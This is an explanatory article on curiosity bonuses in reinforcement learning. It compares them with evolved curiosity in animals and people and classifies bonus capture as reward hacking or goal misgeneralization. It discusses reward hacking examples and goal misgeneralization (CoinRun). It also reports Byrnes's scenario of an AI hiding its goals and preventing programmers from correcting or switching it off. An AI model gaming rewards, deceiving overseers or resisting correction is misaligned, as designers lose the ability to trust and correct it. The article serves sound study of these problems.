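The two would separate if each new worm appeared in the same place as the last one. The bird could then eat at every step by staying where it was, earning 0.147 per step, with nothing for novelty because c would be 1. Moving around would earn it about 0.9 per step, so a bird that maximized its reward would leave an endless supply of food to explore empty corridors. This failure could not affect the search's choice of reward function, because the search tested each one only in worlds where the worm moves.

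These experiments support the second premise well. The search selected rewards for things that did not count toward fitness, even though it could have selected a reward for fitness itself. According to the 2010 paper, such rewards make up for an agent's limitations. If the agents had lived long enough in a stable world, with a learning algorithm sure to find the best policy, a plain reward for fitness would have been enough. The paper quotes a similar argument about people by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. They argue that wanting only descendants would work better for someone who fully understood the world, but that creatures without such understanding do better if they also want food and sex.

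The analogy fits real evolution less closely. Singh and colleagues chose the features that a reward could depend on and tried nearly every candidate on a coarse grid of values, whereas natural selection modifies what already exists.

### Two comparisons under one name

Evolution can stand for two different things in this analogy, and people often confuse them. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, calls them "genome = ML code" and "evolution from scratch" in *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026), part of his series on AI systems that learn as the brain does. For curiosity, the two compare as follows.

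| In nature | Genome as code | Evolution as training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The designer's work on the program | The training process |
| Fitness | What the designer wants done | The reward in training |
| Innate curiosity | The curiosity bonus | A motive that forms inside the trained model |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training | What the model learns or works out after training |
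| What goes wrong | The reward favours something the designer doesn't want | The model pursues something other than the reward |

If the genome is treated as code, an innate drive is part of the reward function, and the agent has to learn how to satisfy it. The blog post *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of hunger, which evolution supplied, while the author worked out that he could open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. Byrnes uses this comparison for brain-like AI because he expects programmers to write the reward function of such a system largely by hand.

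Bonus capture supports the comparison of the genome with code. A designer adds a bonus because it has helped with the task before, the agent learns to collect it, and the task suffers. The noisy TV experiment also includes the change of conditions in the fourth premise, because the bonus had worked before the experimenters put a television in the maze. The agents that encountered the television had no experience of the maze without it, just as a child born today has no experience of a world without cheap sugar. The change still matters because someone chose the reward for its results in the old conditions.

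Bonus capture provides almost no support for the comparison of evolution with training. That comparison raises the worry that training on one reward produces a model with a different goal. An agent watching a noisy TV is collecting the reward it was trained on, so its behaviour isn't evidence of a separate motive. Better evidence would be an agent that still sought novelty when this earned it nothing and didn't help with its task.

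Even if the genome is treated as code, the two cases differ in that no animal receives a reward for fitness itself. As the 2010 paper points out, even sex only predicts reproductive success, though more directly than childhood play does. An agent with a curiosity bonus also receives the task reward, which is a more direct measure of what the designer wants than any human drive is of fitness. This should make it easier to keep the agent on its task. Even so, the agents in Montezuma's Revenge that went back and forth through a doorway were also receiving the task reward.

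### The designer can read and change the bonus

Selection is slow to correct a drive. Yudkowsky notes that overeating is such a recent problem that evolution has hardly changed human taste buds. A designer can read the reward function, watch what the agent does and lower the bonus weight the same day. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky says that a human engineer, unlike evolution, would have told a creature that can plan that fatty food and sex usually help it reproduce, and then removed the separate drives.

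Byrnes calls the designer's method "the usual agent debugging loop". Designers train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. For the circling boat, they could add waypoints along the course. Byrnes thinks this loop explains why reinforcement learning produces many good results even though designers often get the reward wrong at first.

Byrnes expects the method to fail eventually. Just as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an AI system that plans well enough would prepare for programmers who might turn it off or edit it. It might hide what it wants until they can no longer interfere. Byrnes is less worried about curiosity than about other unwanted motives, because he thinks designers could switch the bonus off once a system is intelligent enough. But they might have to find the right moment by trial and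 error, which is difficult if the system is trying to deceive them.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, reject the idea that correction will suddenly stop working. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) describes a long range between powerless systems and systems that could take over the world. It places Microsoft in the middle, since nobody can easily switch it off but it can't conquer everyone. They argue that developers would see problems in systems of intermediate power and correct them, as engineers did with cars and planes.

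The objection succeeds for the agents researchers have studied. Burda and colleagues saw an agent stuck at a doorway and had a better bonus to replace the one that caused the problem. The analogy therefore gives little reason to expect bonus capture to last when designers notice it and can retrain the agent. Byrnes's reply requires an agent that can recognize a coming correction and has some reason to prevent it. A game-playing agent in front of a noisy TV lacks the knowledge to recognize a correction and the skill to prevent it.

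### A bonus written by hand

Another difference is that selection finds drives through blind trial and error, while a designer writes the bonus for a known purpose. A designer can therefore use theoretical results, such as the guarantee that comes with potential-based shaping. No animal drive has a similar guarantee. The 2010 paper notes that the influence of shaping rewards fades as the agent learns, whereas curiosity in animals lasts as long as their other drives.

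But this difference also puts the designer at a disadvantage. In the hungry-thirsty world, the search tested each thirst penalty against fitness and discarded the harmful ones. Selection likewise removes drives that reduce fitness, as long as conditions stay the same for long enough. A designer who sets the bonus weight to 0.01 without tuning hasn't tested it this way. The designer can know what a bonus is for without knowing how large it should be, so a bonus written by hand can go wrong in the first environment, before any conditions have changed.

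Designers also run a small search when they try several bonuses on a few games and keep those that score well. A bonus that passes this test may still fail in a game with something like a television in it. Researchers have automated the search for curiosity bonuses, which makes the process more like natural selection.

### Training as a lifetime

Many critics of the analogy think that training an AI system resembles an animal's learning during its life much more than it resembles evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) uses this difference to argue against the prediction of a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly grow much faster. Proponents of the prediction point out that evolution slowly produced human brains, which then learned far faster than evolution could improve them. They expect training to produce something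 that outpaces training in the same way.

Pope answers that evolution differs from training because everything animals learn is lost when they die. The animals of one generation together take billions of learning steps, but they leave only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits. A network in training, by contrast, begins each episode with what it learned in the earlier ones.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, objects that his account of evolutionary history is misleading. What an animal learns is certainly not always lost when it dies. For example, the Asterisk essay notes that young songbirds learn their songs by listening to older birds. But this dispute is about how fast abilities grow, while a curiosity bonus raises a question about motives.

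Barnett and colleagues make the corresponding argument about motives. Selection can act only on the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, adjusts every parameter in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to training a program that then trains a network, and say it would be no surprise if the final network had odd quirks. Direct training, they argue, should give much more predictable results. For example, a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

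This is a serious objection to comparing evolution with training. A human genome has to influence behaviour through decades of learning that selection can't control, but a training process doesn't have this limitation. This makes the human case weaker evidence that a trained model's goals will differ from what its reward specifies, though they still might.

The objection doesn't affect the comparison of the genome with code, in which training already corresponds to a lifetime of learning and the bonus to an innate drive. It even supports that comparison, because if training reliably instils what the reward favours, an agent trained on a task reward plus a curiosity bonus should reliably learn to seek novelty. The child in the example also has innate drives. According to the Asterisk essay, humans have instincts for social bonding and mimicry, which presumably help children adopt the views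 of the people around them. A designer who adds a bonus is changing the learner's drives, so a parallel with lifetime learning is no reason to expect the bonus to be harmless.

### Whether evolution counts as evidence

Barnett and colleagues' essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by current methods will end up with strange preferences that nobody can predict. The book supports this with the example of evolution, since nobody could easily have predicted that humans would come to enjoy ice cream. Barnett and colleagues say the theory is unfalsifiable because it makes no testable predictions about present systems. They add that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite from real systems, such as blackmail, cheating and flattery, is recognizably human and so doesn't support a theory of alien motives.

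Some readers replied in the comments that arguments about future systems have to rely partly on logic, because weaker systems may not show the behaviour in question. That is reasonable, but Barnett and colleagues dispute how similar training and evolution are, and logic alone doesn't establish that.

Barnett and colleagues' criticism applies less to the argument about curiosity bonuses. Researchers can test its specific prediction, that an agent will neglect its task for novelty, by changing the size of the bonus or adding a television to the agent's environment. Barnett and colleagues themselves regard reward hacking as one of the more plausible risks from future AI because existing systems already do it. Experiments on small agents show the effect directly, so the evolutionary case is hardly needed as evidence about them.

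Evolution is more informative than those simple agents about whether a learner would give up a proxy motive once it understood where the motive came from. Humans have understood natural selection for more than a century and still use contraception. Byrnes quotes a thought experiment by Scott Alexander in which aliens arrive, say that they created us, and explain that we were supposed to eat our children. We could believe them and still refuse an operation that would make us want to do it. An advanced AI system might likewise realize that its designers meant novelty only as a means, and still seek it when it no longer helped.

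This shows that understanding a designer's intention doesn't guarantee adopting it. However, nobody ever rewarded humans for doing something because natural selection favours it, whereas designers can reward an AI system for following their intentions. Humans are also only one case. They are good evidence that a proxy motive can survive in a creature that understands where the motive came from, but weak evidence of how often this would happen in systems that people train and correct.

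## What human and animal curiosity shows about the analogy

Curiosity is the evolved drive most like a curiosity bonus. Human curiosity is a proxy motive only if people want knowledge for its own sake and keep seeking it when it isn't useful to them.

Everyday examples can't settle whether people want knowledge for its own sake, because almost any fact might turn out to be useful. Researchers therefore study non-instrumental information seeking, in which people seek information that cannot affect any of their decisions. Suppose a student has handed in an exam and none of her plans depends on the mark. Information about the mark then has no instrumental value, so if she cared about knowledge only as a means, she wouldn't pay even a small sum to learn the mark a day early.

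### Monkeys that pay for advance news

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, gave two rhesus monkeys a choice between two colours on a screen. The monkey chose by looking at one, and a shape appeared. After 2.25 seconds the monkey received either a large drink of water (about 1 ml) or a tiny one (0.04 ml), with equal probability whichever colour it had chosen. After one colour, the shape showed which drink was coming, with a cross for the large one and waves for the small one. After the other colour, the same two shapes appeared at random. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time, and the other almost always did.

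To test whether the monkeys used the news to get their mouths ready for the water, the experimenters added a second shape that always revealed the size of the drink 1.5 seconds before it arrived. This gave the monkeys time to prepare whichever colour they chose, but they still preferred to know at once. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys changed their choices to match.

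The subjects in this experiment gave up nothing to get the news early. Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, found that monkeys would also give up water for early news. Their monkeys chose between gambles that differed in how much water they could win and in whether they would learn the result early. The water came at the same time either way. In the University of Rochester's announcement of the results, Hayden compared the choice to one between a scratch-off lottery ticket and a ticket for a draw after the evening news.

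The experimenters found pairs of gambles that a monkey liked equally, which let them measure how much water it would give up for information it couldn't use. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, put the amount at about 25% of the value of the reward, while the university's announcement gives 25% as the most the monkeys would sacrifice.

Other species do this too. In *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*, Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023) trained mice on a similar task with smells. The mice gave up water to learn about an uncertain reward, even though knowing about it did not change what they received. Kidd and Hayden describe pigeons that preferred an option averaging two food pellets to one averaging three, as long as the smaller option came with a reliable signal of whether food was coming.

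### Knowledge, good news and surprise

An animal might choose the informative colour without wanting knowledge. The cross always comes before a large drink, so a monkey may enjoy seeing it. If it enjoys the cross more than it dislikes the waves, it will choose the informative colour. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. A related possibility is savouring, the pleasure of looking forward to something. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* shows that a model based on savouring can reproduce the monkeys' choices in a later version of the task. That version had three colours, one of which led to an informative shape only half the time.

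Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka say their experiment cannot distinguish between these mechanisms. In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016) studied where monkeys looked when looking earned them nothing. They concluded that the monkeys wanted to reduce uncertainty and also liked to look at signs that a reward was coming, and that the balance between the two varied from monkey to monkey.

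The brain recordings show that news acts like a reward, whichever mechanism is responsible. Dopamine neurons fire more when an animal's prospects are better than expected and less when they are worse. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded 47 cells that they identified as dopamine neurons from their firing patterns. On average, the cells responded more strongly to the informative colour than to the random one, and the difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information. Hayden describes a monkey's choice between gambles as depending on the value of the water it might win plus the value of finding out. This sum has the same form as a task reward plus a weighted bonus.

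However, the monkeys' curiosity rewards something different from what most curiosity bonuses reward. A prediction-error bonus would have led an agent to choose the colour the monkeys avoided. The table shows what an agent that knows the rules of the task can predict after each choice.

| Colour chosen | Which shape appears | Which drink arrives | Unpredictable events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Unpredictable | Predictable from the shape | 1 |
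| Random | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | 2 |

The random colour gives twice as many surprises, but the agent can learn nothing from the extra surprise. This colour works as a small noisy TV, but the monkeys turned it down. The other standard bonuses don't explain their choices either. A bonus based on visit counts would favour whichever colour the agent had chosen less often. A learning-progress bonus would fall to zero for both colours, because after enough trials the agent has nothing left to learn about how the task works.

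People have something closer to an engineer's novelty bonus. In an experiment that Kidd and Hayden review, people repeatedly chose among four pictures and had to learn by trial which ones paid best. Some pictures were new to them and others were familiar, but this did not affect the payoffs. People still chose new pictures more often, as if novelty added to the reward they expected.

### People who accept shocks to find out

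If animals seek information only to get good news, people should lose interest when the best possible news is neutral. Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, tested whether people would try to resolve uncertainty even when they expected to regret it. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* describes their first experiment, in which 54 students each waited alone in a room with a pile of pens. Half the pens gave an electric shock when clicked. The experimenters told 27 students which pens these were and told the other 27 only that some pens gave shocks.

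The uninformed students clicked about five pens on average and the informed ones about three, according to IBTimes UK's *Curiosity killed the cat*. If each click has an even chance of giving a shock, five clicks bring two or three shocks on average. Pacific Standard's *Aren’t You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?* describes another experiment, in which 53 students sat in front of 48 buttons labeled "nails", "water" or "?". The "nails" buttons played fingernails on a chalkboard, the "water" buttons played running water, and the "?" buttons could play either. Students clicked more when they didn't know what they would hear.

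Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* reports that people who faced uncertainty and acted to resolve it felt worse overall than people who knew the outcomes. According to Medical Xpress (2016), people clicked fewer pens and felt happier when Hsee and Ruan first asked them to predict how they would feel about their choice.

Boredom probably explains some of the clicking, since the students had nothing else to do. But both groups were waiting with the same kind of pens, so boredom alone doesn't explain why the uninformed students clicked more. A better objection is that the students may have thought the shocks were trivial, because an experimenter had left the pens out for anyone to pick up.

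Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, later gave people a more deliberate choice. They showed them magic tricks and let them gamble for the chance to satisfy their curiosity, at the risk of an electric shock. Other gambles were for food. In another experiment, the British Psychological Society explains, the prize was a better chance of learning the answer to a trivia question, such as which food never spoils. People in several samples risked shocks for this knowledge. The striatum, a part of the brain involved in processing rewards, was more active when people chose to gamble, whether out of curiosity or hunger. The society warns that it is uncertain what such activity means.

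People even seek knowledge that is likely to hurt them. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (Lau, Sakaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong urge to learn how a different choice would have turned out, even though the answer can bring regret.

The shock experiments are the clearest evidence that curiosity meets both conditions for a proxy motive. The participants could expect no practical benefit, and in the pen experiment there was no good news to find out either. But the experiments show only that people will accept small harms to satisfy their curiosity. The participants gave up nothing comparable to the whole task that an agent gives up when it gets stuck in front of a noisy TV.

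### Whether people fall for a noisy TV

Slot machines resemble a noisy TV in that no player can learn to predict the next spin, yet some adults play for hours. The researchers who studied the pigeons that settled for less food have compared the birds to human gamblers. But a slot machine also pays out money, so its attraction doesn't show that randomness alone can hold a person's attention.

Infants give cleaner evidence because they aren't paid to watch. In an experiment by Kidd and two colleagues, infants of 7 and 8 months watched three boxes on a screen reveal the objects inside them one at a time, in sequences that were sometimes easy to predict and sometimes not. The experimenters recorded when each infant looked away for a full second. Infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. An agent with a prediction-error bonus would keep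 watching the very surprising events.

Adults show a similar pattern with trivia questions. Kidd and Hayden report that people were least curious when they had no idea of the answer or were almost sure of it, and most curious when they had a guess they didn't quite trust. One explanation is that people prefer things they are ready to learn.

Children's play suggests that they want explanations as well as novelty. In a 2007 study by Schulz and Bonawitz, an adult and a child pressed two levers on a red box at the same time, and two puppets popped up. The child couldn't tell which lever worked which puppet. The experimenters then brought out a new yellow box and left the child to play. Children in this group mostly went back to the red box, whereas an agent driven only by a novelty bonus would have chosen the yellow one.

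These results make it unlikely that people are drawn to surprise itself. They are weaker evidence that people recognize and discount noise. An infant may look away from a surprising event because it is too much to take in, without having realized that there is nothing to learn. An adult with no clue about a trivia question could still learn the answer easily, so the question isn't noise.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, suggest how a brain might discount noise. Their artificial agents predict what they will see next and how much error randomness is likely to cause in that prediction. As in Curiosity-Critic, this estimate reduces the bonus. In grid worlds with a television they could switch on, these agents explored almost as widely as they did without it. Agents with a plain prediction-error bonus visited far fewer places.

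Mavor-Parker and colleagues based the design on a theory about acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. According to Yu and Dayan's earlier version of the theory, acetylcholine signals how unreliable the brain expects its own predictions to be. Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose more specifically that it signals unreliability due to randomness, not to ignorance that experience could reduce. They offer no new brain measurements to support this.

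They do describe an experiment that could test it. A rodent runs along a virtual corridor with two spots where it can respond for a reward. Responding at the first spot moves the animal to a random position, while responding at the second always moves it to the same position. If acetylcholine signals randomness, its level should stay high at the first spot and fall at the second as the animal learns. If it signals what the animal has yet to learn, its level should eventually fall at both. Even the result they predict would show only that the brain keeps track of noise. Researchers would still have to show that animals become less curious about something because their brains have marked it as noise.

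### A weight that changes with circumstances

A designer usually gives the curiosity bonus a single weight, which stays fixed or follows a schedule. The strength of curiosity in people and animals depends on much more.

Curiosity fades with exposure, as most curiosity bonuses do. Infants pay less attention to something the more they see it. But the psychologist George Loewenstein, whose theory Kidd and Hayden summarize, holds that a little information first makes people more curious, because it shows them a gap in what they know, and that their curiosity declines only when they have learned enough to fill the gap. A bonus based on visit counts does not rise at first in this way.

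Hunger changes curiosity too. Kamath, Lodder and Bilsel (2025), in *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, note that hunger makes animals explore more and take more risks, which helps them find food. They trace these changes in exploration to dopamine signals in one part of the striatum. An engineer could imitate this with a curiosity bonus whose weight rises when task reward is scarce and falls when the agent has found a dependable source. The agent would then have less reason to keep exploring after it had found the goal.

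Blanchard's monkeys also gave up more water to learn the result of a large gamble than of a small one. This makes some sense, because information about something important is more often worth having. Raising the stakes therefore did not make their curiosity negligible, whereas a large enough reward for the goal will outweigh a designer's curiosity bonus of fixed size. But the monkeys' information was about the drink itself, so a larger drink might not make them give up more water for information about something else.

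Other people also influence curiosity. Someone may badly want to read a friend's diary but leave it closed because the friend would be hurt. Teaching has subtler effects. Kidd and Hayden review work by Bonawitz and colleagues in which children who had been partly taught how a new toy worked played with it for less time and discovered fewer of its functions than children who had not. A culture that teaches children a great deal therefore also affects what they investigate on their own.

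Hunger, fear and loyalty compete with human curiosity and each respond to different things, which may explain why curiosity rarely takes over a person's whole life. In most experiments on bonus capture, the curiosity bonus competed only with a task reward that the agent had seldom or never received.

### Curiosity as a rule of thumb

Someone could accept every experiment above and still deny that curiosity is a misdirected drive. A smoke alarm that goes off when toast burns is working as it should, because an alarm that never reacted to toast might miss a fire. Similarly, people can seldom foresee which facts will matter later, so it may be sensible to collect information whenever doing so takes little effort. The information in the experiments is useless only because the experimenters deliberately made it useless.

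Wang and Hayden (2020) make a version of this argument in *Latent learning, cognitive maps, and curiosity*. They propose that curiosity motivates latent learning, which doesn't depend on immediate reward. For example, an animal may learn its way around a place before there is food there, then use that knowledge when food appears. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, the simulated agents that practised opening empty boxes gained the same kind of advantage.

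Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka propose more specifically that animals want advance news of rewards because it helps them learn. Animals learn from signs of a coming reward as well as from the reward itself, and learning from signs is faster and more reliable. An animal that lived where nothing predicted food would learn slowly, so it should prefer places with informative signs. They point out that standard models of dopamine learning depend on such signs but assign no value to finding them. They hypothesize that the monkeys' preference is a useful feature of the learning system.

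In an experiment that supports the general idea, Gruber and colleagues showed people photographs of unfamiliar faces between trivia questions. People later remembered the faces better if they had seen them while curious about an answer. Curiosity improved their learning of things they weren't curious about, which would be useful in a drive that prepares people for needs they cannot foresee.

Both readings can be true, however, because curiosity may be a good rule of thumb from the standpoint of natural selection while each animal still wants information for its own sake. Kidd and Hayden consider a monkey that has evolved to seek information in most situations, and they think that whether its curiosity is genuine would be a hard philosophical problem. The monkey's behavior when the rule stops working matters more for the analogy with a bonus. A learner that seeks information only because it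 is usually useful should stop when it can tell that the information is useless, whereas a learner with a proxy motive will continue, at least if it gives up little by doing so.

Blanchard's monkeys played the gambling task over and over and kept giving up some of their reward to see the results early. Hayden said that they never got bored of it. They may never have worked out that the early results were useless. But the monkeys in the 2009 experiment changed their choices when the colours changed meaning, so monkeys can learn the rules of such a task, and Blanchard's had plenty of opportunity to learn how much reward they were giving up.

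People also explore more when exploring will be more useful. In another study that Kidd and Hayden review, people tried unfamiliar options more when they had more choices left in which to use what they learned. This shows that they treat some information as a means, though they may also have a separate desire for information they can't use.

The students clicked fewer pens after predicting their feelings, which fits both the rule-of-thumb reading and the proxy-motive reading. Thinking about the consequences might have led them to drop a rule of thumb, but a student who wanted to know for its own sake would also click less after a vivid reminder of the shocks, because she doesn't want to be in pain. A better experiment would remind people that the answer is useless without mentioning the shocks, and researchers could put a similar choice to an AI system. This reminder should stop most of the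 clicking if curiosity is only a rule of thumb that people apply, but most people should still want to know if it is a proxy motive.

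## Whether pursuing the bonus is reward hacking or goal misgeneralization

An agent that neglects its task for novelty may be reward hacking, which means the reward the designer wrote is flawed, or it may show goal misgeneralization, which means the reward was right but the agent learned to pursue something else. The two problems need different fixes, and researchers don't all classify bonus capture the same way.

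### Rewards that an agent can game

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes reward hacking as an easy solution that formally maximizes the designer's objective but defeats its purpose. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes. The paper points out that, for the agent, this is as valid a way to earn reward as any other. In another example, a designer notices that robots that clean more also use more bleach, so the designer rewards bleach use. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. A curiosity bonus relies on a similar correlation, since agents that see more new places usually find the goal more often.

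Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let J₁ be the expected return of a policy under the true reward and J₂ its expected return under a proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. With a curiosity bonus, the true reward is the task reward, and the proxy is the task reward plus the weighted bonus. In the earlier example of a goal 100 steps away, a steady bonus of 0.02 per step made wandering forever worth more in total than walking to the goal. An agent that wanders instead of walking to the goal therefore gets more proxy reward but less task reward, so the pair is hackable.

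Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly all pairs of rewards are hackable if the agent can choose any policy, including stochastic ones. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies the same way and pairs in which one reward treats all policies as equal. Potential-based shaping is safe because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Any fixed bonus that changes the ranking, however small its weight, creates at least two policies that the task reward and the total reward rank in opposite orders. But these may both be poor policies that training would never produce, so a designer can't use the theorem to estimate how likely bonus capture is.

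*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment, such as a glitch that lets the agent skip the challenge. Designers usually fix whichever of the two is flawed. The paper calls the boundary fuzzy, and the noisy TV is an example. Burda and colleagues could have fixed the problem by changing the bonus or by removing the television from the maze, but a designer whose agent will work among real televisions can only change the bonus.

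### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They say it occurs when an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels and learned to reach the coin reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the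 level, generally ignoring the coin.

The agent still picked up many coins because they lay on its route. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version of the experiment, in which the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the internal state of such an agent doesn't represent the coin at all.

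In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. This excludes an agent that has lost its skill. When they turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, and they don't count this failure as goal misgeneralization.

"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" includes an example that looks like curiosity but involves no curiosity bonus. Gopher, a large language model, received ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then works out a sum. When asked for 6 + 2, the model first replied, "What's 6?" It could have answered at once, but every example had included questions. An observer could mistake this for a desire for information when the model was only following the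 pattern of asking before answering.

### Outer and inner alignment

Many writers discuss the same failures in terms of outer and inner alignment, a distinction from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the programmers want, and inner alignment means that the objective the trained model pursues matches the training objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats a misspecified goal as a failure of outer alignment. Byrnes notes in *The technical alignment problem* that people also use the term "goal misgeneralization" for failures of inner alignment.

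The second match is only approximate. Hubinger and colleagues define inner alignment for optimizers, which are models that search through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the model. They give the bottle cap as an example of something that serves a purpose without searching for anything. A small network that turns each picture directly into a button press may not search either, yet it can still misgeneralize. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate a learned optimizer.

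### Five cases

In a footnote, Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralization by the agent's score on the reward it was trained on. The score is high if the agent is exploiting a misspecified reward and low if its goal has misgeneralized. To apply this test to a curious agent, we can check whether it earns more training reward by neglecting the task than it would by doing it.

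The test has to use the reward that changed the network, including any bonus. Researchers often treat exploration bonuses as part of the training method and leave them out when they describe the reward. Langosco and colleagues, for example, say that everything except the coin is worth 0, but their training settings include a small entropy bonus, which favours policies that keep their actions varied.

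| Case | Does the behaviour score high on the reward used? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The agent watches a noisy TV while the bonus is on | Yes, if the television pays enough | Reward hacking |
| The bonus weight is too high | Yes | Reward hacking |
| The agent still seeks novelty after the designer removes the bonus | No, if it has since trained on the task reward alone | Goal misgeneralization |
| The agent is stuck because training stopped early | No | Unfinished learning |
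| A person does science and has no children | Yes for innate drives, no for fitness | Depends on what counts as the reward |

In the earlier calculation, staying at the noisy TV can be worth more than walking to a distant goal, even with a small bonus. The agent then earns a high total reward by staying there and fails at its task. Lidayan and colleagues also call this reward hacking, which they define as settling on behaviour that maximizes the summed reward at the expense of the real reward.

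**A bonus weight that is too high** can cause the same failure without a television. The agent may visit places that really are new and learn something in each, so the bonus measures novelty correctly and only its weight is wrong. The formal definition counts this as reward hacking because the task reward ranks finishing above exploring, while the sum of the task reward and the bonus ranks exploring above finishing. The description by Amodei and colleagues fits less well, since the agent hasn't found a clever trick.

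If the designer switches the bonus off and stops training, the agent will normally keep seeking novelty as before. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a trained model's output no longer depends on the training objective. The agent is still following a policy that the old reward favoured, so the original fault was in the reward.

The classification changes if the designer continues training on the task reward alone. Suppose that during this stage the goal is always in the last unexplored room, so an agent that seeks novelty does well. The designer then puts the agent in a maze with the goal in plain view and an unfamiliar corridor leading away from it. If the agent can reach the goal but explores the corridor instead, this is goal misgeneralization, because the agent scores poorly on a reward that was correct throughout the last stage of training. The earlier bonus may still have caused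 the agent to learn to seek novelty.

**Training that stopped early.** Some of the agents in the maze with a television learned to reach the goal consistently when they trained for longer. If the goal was worth more than the television in those runs, an agent that stopped training before then hadn't finished learning, and was neither hacking the summed reward nor misapplying a lesson it had mastered. Hubinger and colleagues note that early in training, a model's objective can be arbitrarily far from the training objective even on the training problems. Such an agent looks the same as a reward hacker, but an observer can tell them apart by comparing the total reward for staying at the television with the total for going to the goal.

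For agents that never stop learning, however, Shah and colleagues treat all past experience as training and the present as the test. In one experiment, the agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As its skill improved, it usually cut down every tree, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. Shah and colleagues count the destructive period as goal misgeneralization because chopping as fast as possible had always earned reward until then. On this view, a temporary episode of bonus capture could also count, provided the agent already had the skill to reach the goal.

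A scientist may satisfy her curiosity through a lifetime of research and leave no descendants. If the genome is compared to code, her innate drives are the reward and fitness is what the designer wanted. Her case is then reward hacking, because she scores high on the reward but fails at its purpose. If evolution is compared to training, fitness itself is the reward. Her case is then goal misgeneralization, because she scores low on the reward while acting competently in conditions unlike those of her ancestors. Hubinger and colleagues use the decision not to have children as an example in this second sense. Byrnes adopted their terms for the comparison with code and warns readers not to confuse the two uses.

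The same ambiguity occurs in AI when a program chooses the reward, as in Singh and colleagues' bird experiment, where a search chose the reward for novelty. In a world where the worms always appeared in one place, a bird that left them to explore would score high on the reward it learned from and low on the fitness measure the search used. An engineer who could change only the bird's reward would consider that reward faulty, while one in charge of the search would consider the fitness measure correct but applied in too few kinds of world.

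### A separate name for a bonus that works

*Goal Hijacking*, a blog post about intrinsic rewards, proposes a separate category for some of these failures. It uses "reward hacking" only for exploiting a misspecified stand-in for the true goal. In goal hijacking, the bonus works as intended, but pursuing it completely replaces pursuing the task. In the post's hypothetical example, an agent in a vast open world can always find something new, so exploring forever can be worth more than finishing the task.

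This is the second case in the table, and the distinction helps a designer choose a fix. A bonus that ignores noise wouldn't help here, so the designer has to limit the size or duration of the bonus.

The need for a new category is less clear. The agent optimizes the sum of the task reward and the bonus, and if the bonus is too large, that sum misspecifies the task. The post also blurs its own distinction by classifying wireheading as a form of hijacking. In wireheading, an agent takes control of the process that computes its reward and sets the reward to the maximum, so the bonus no longer works as intended.

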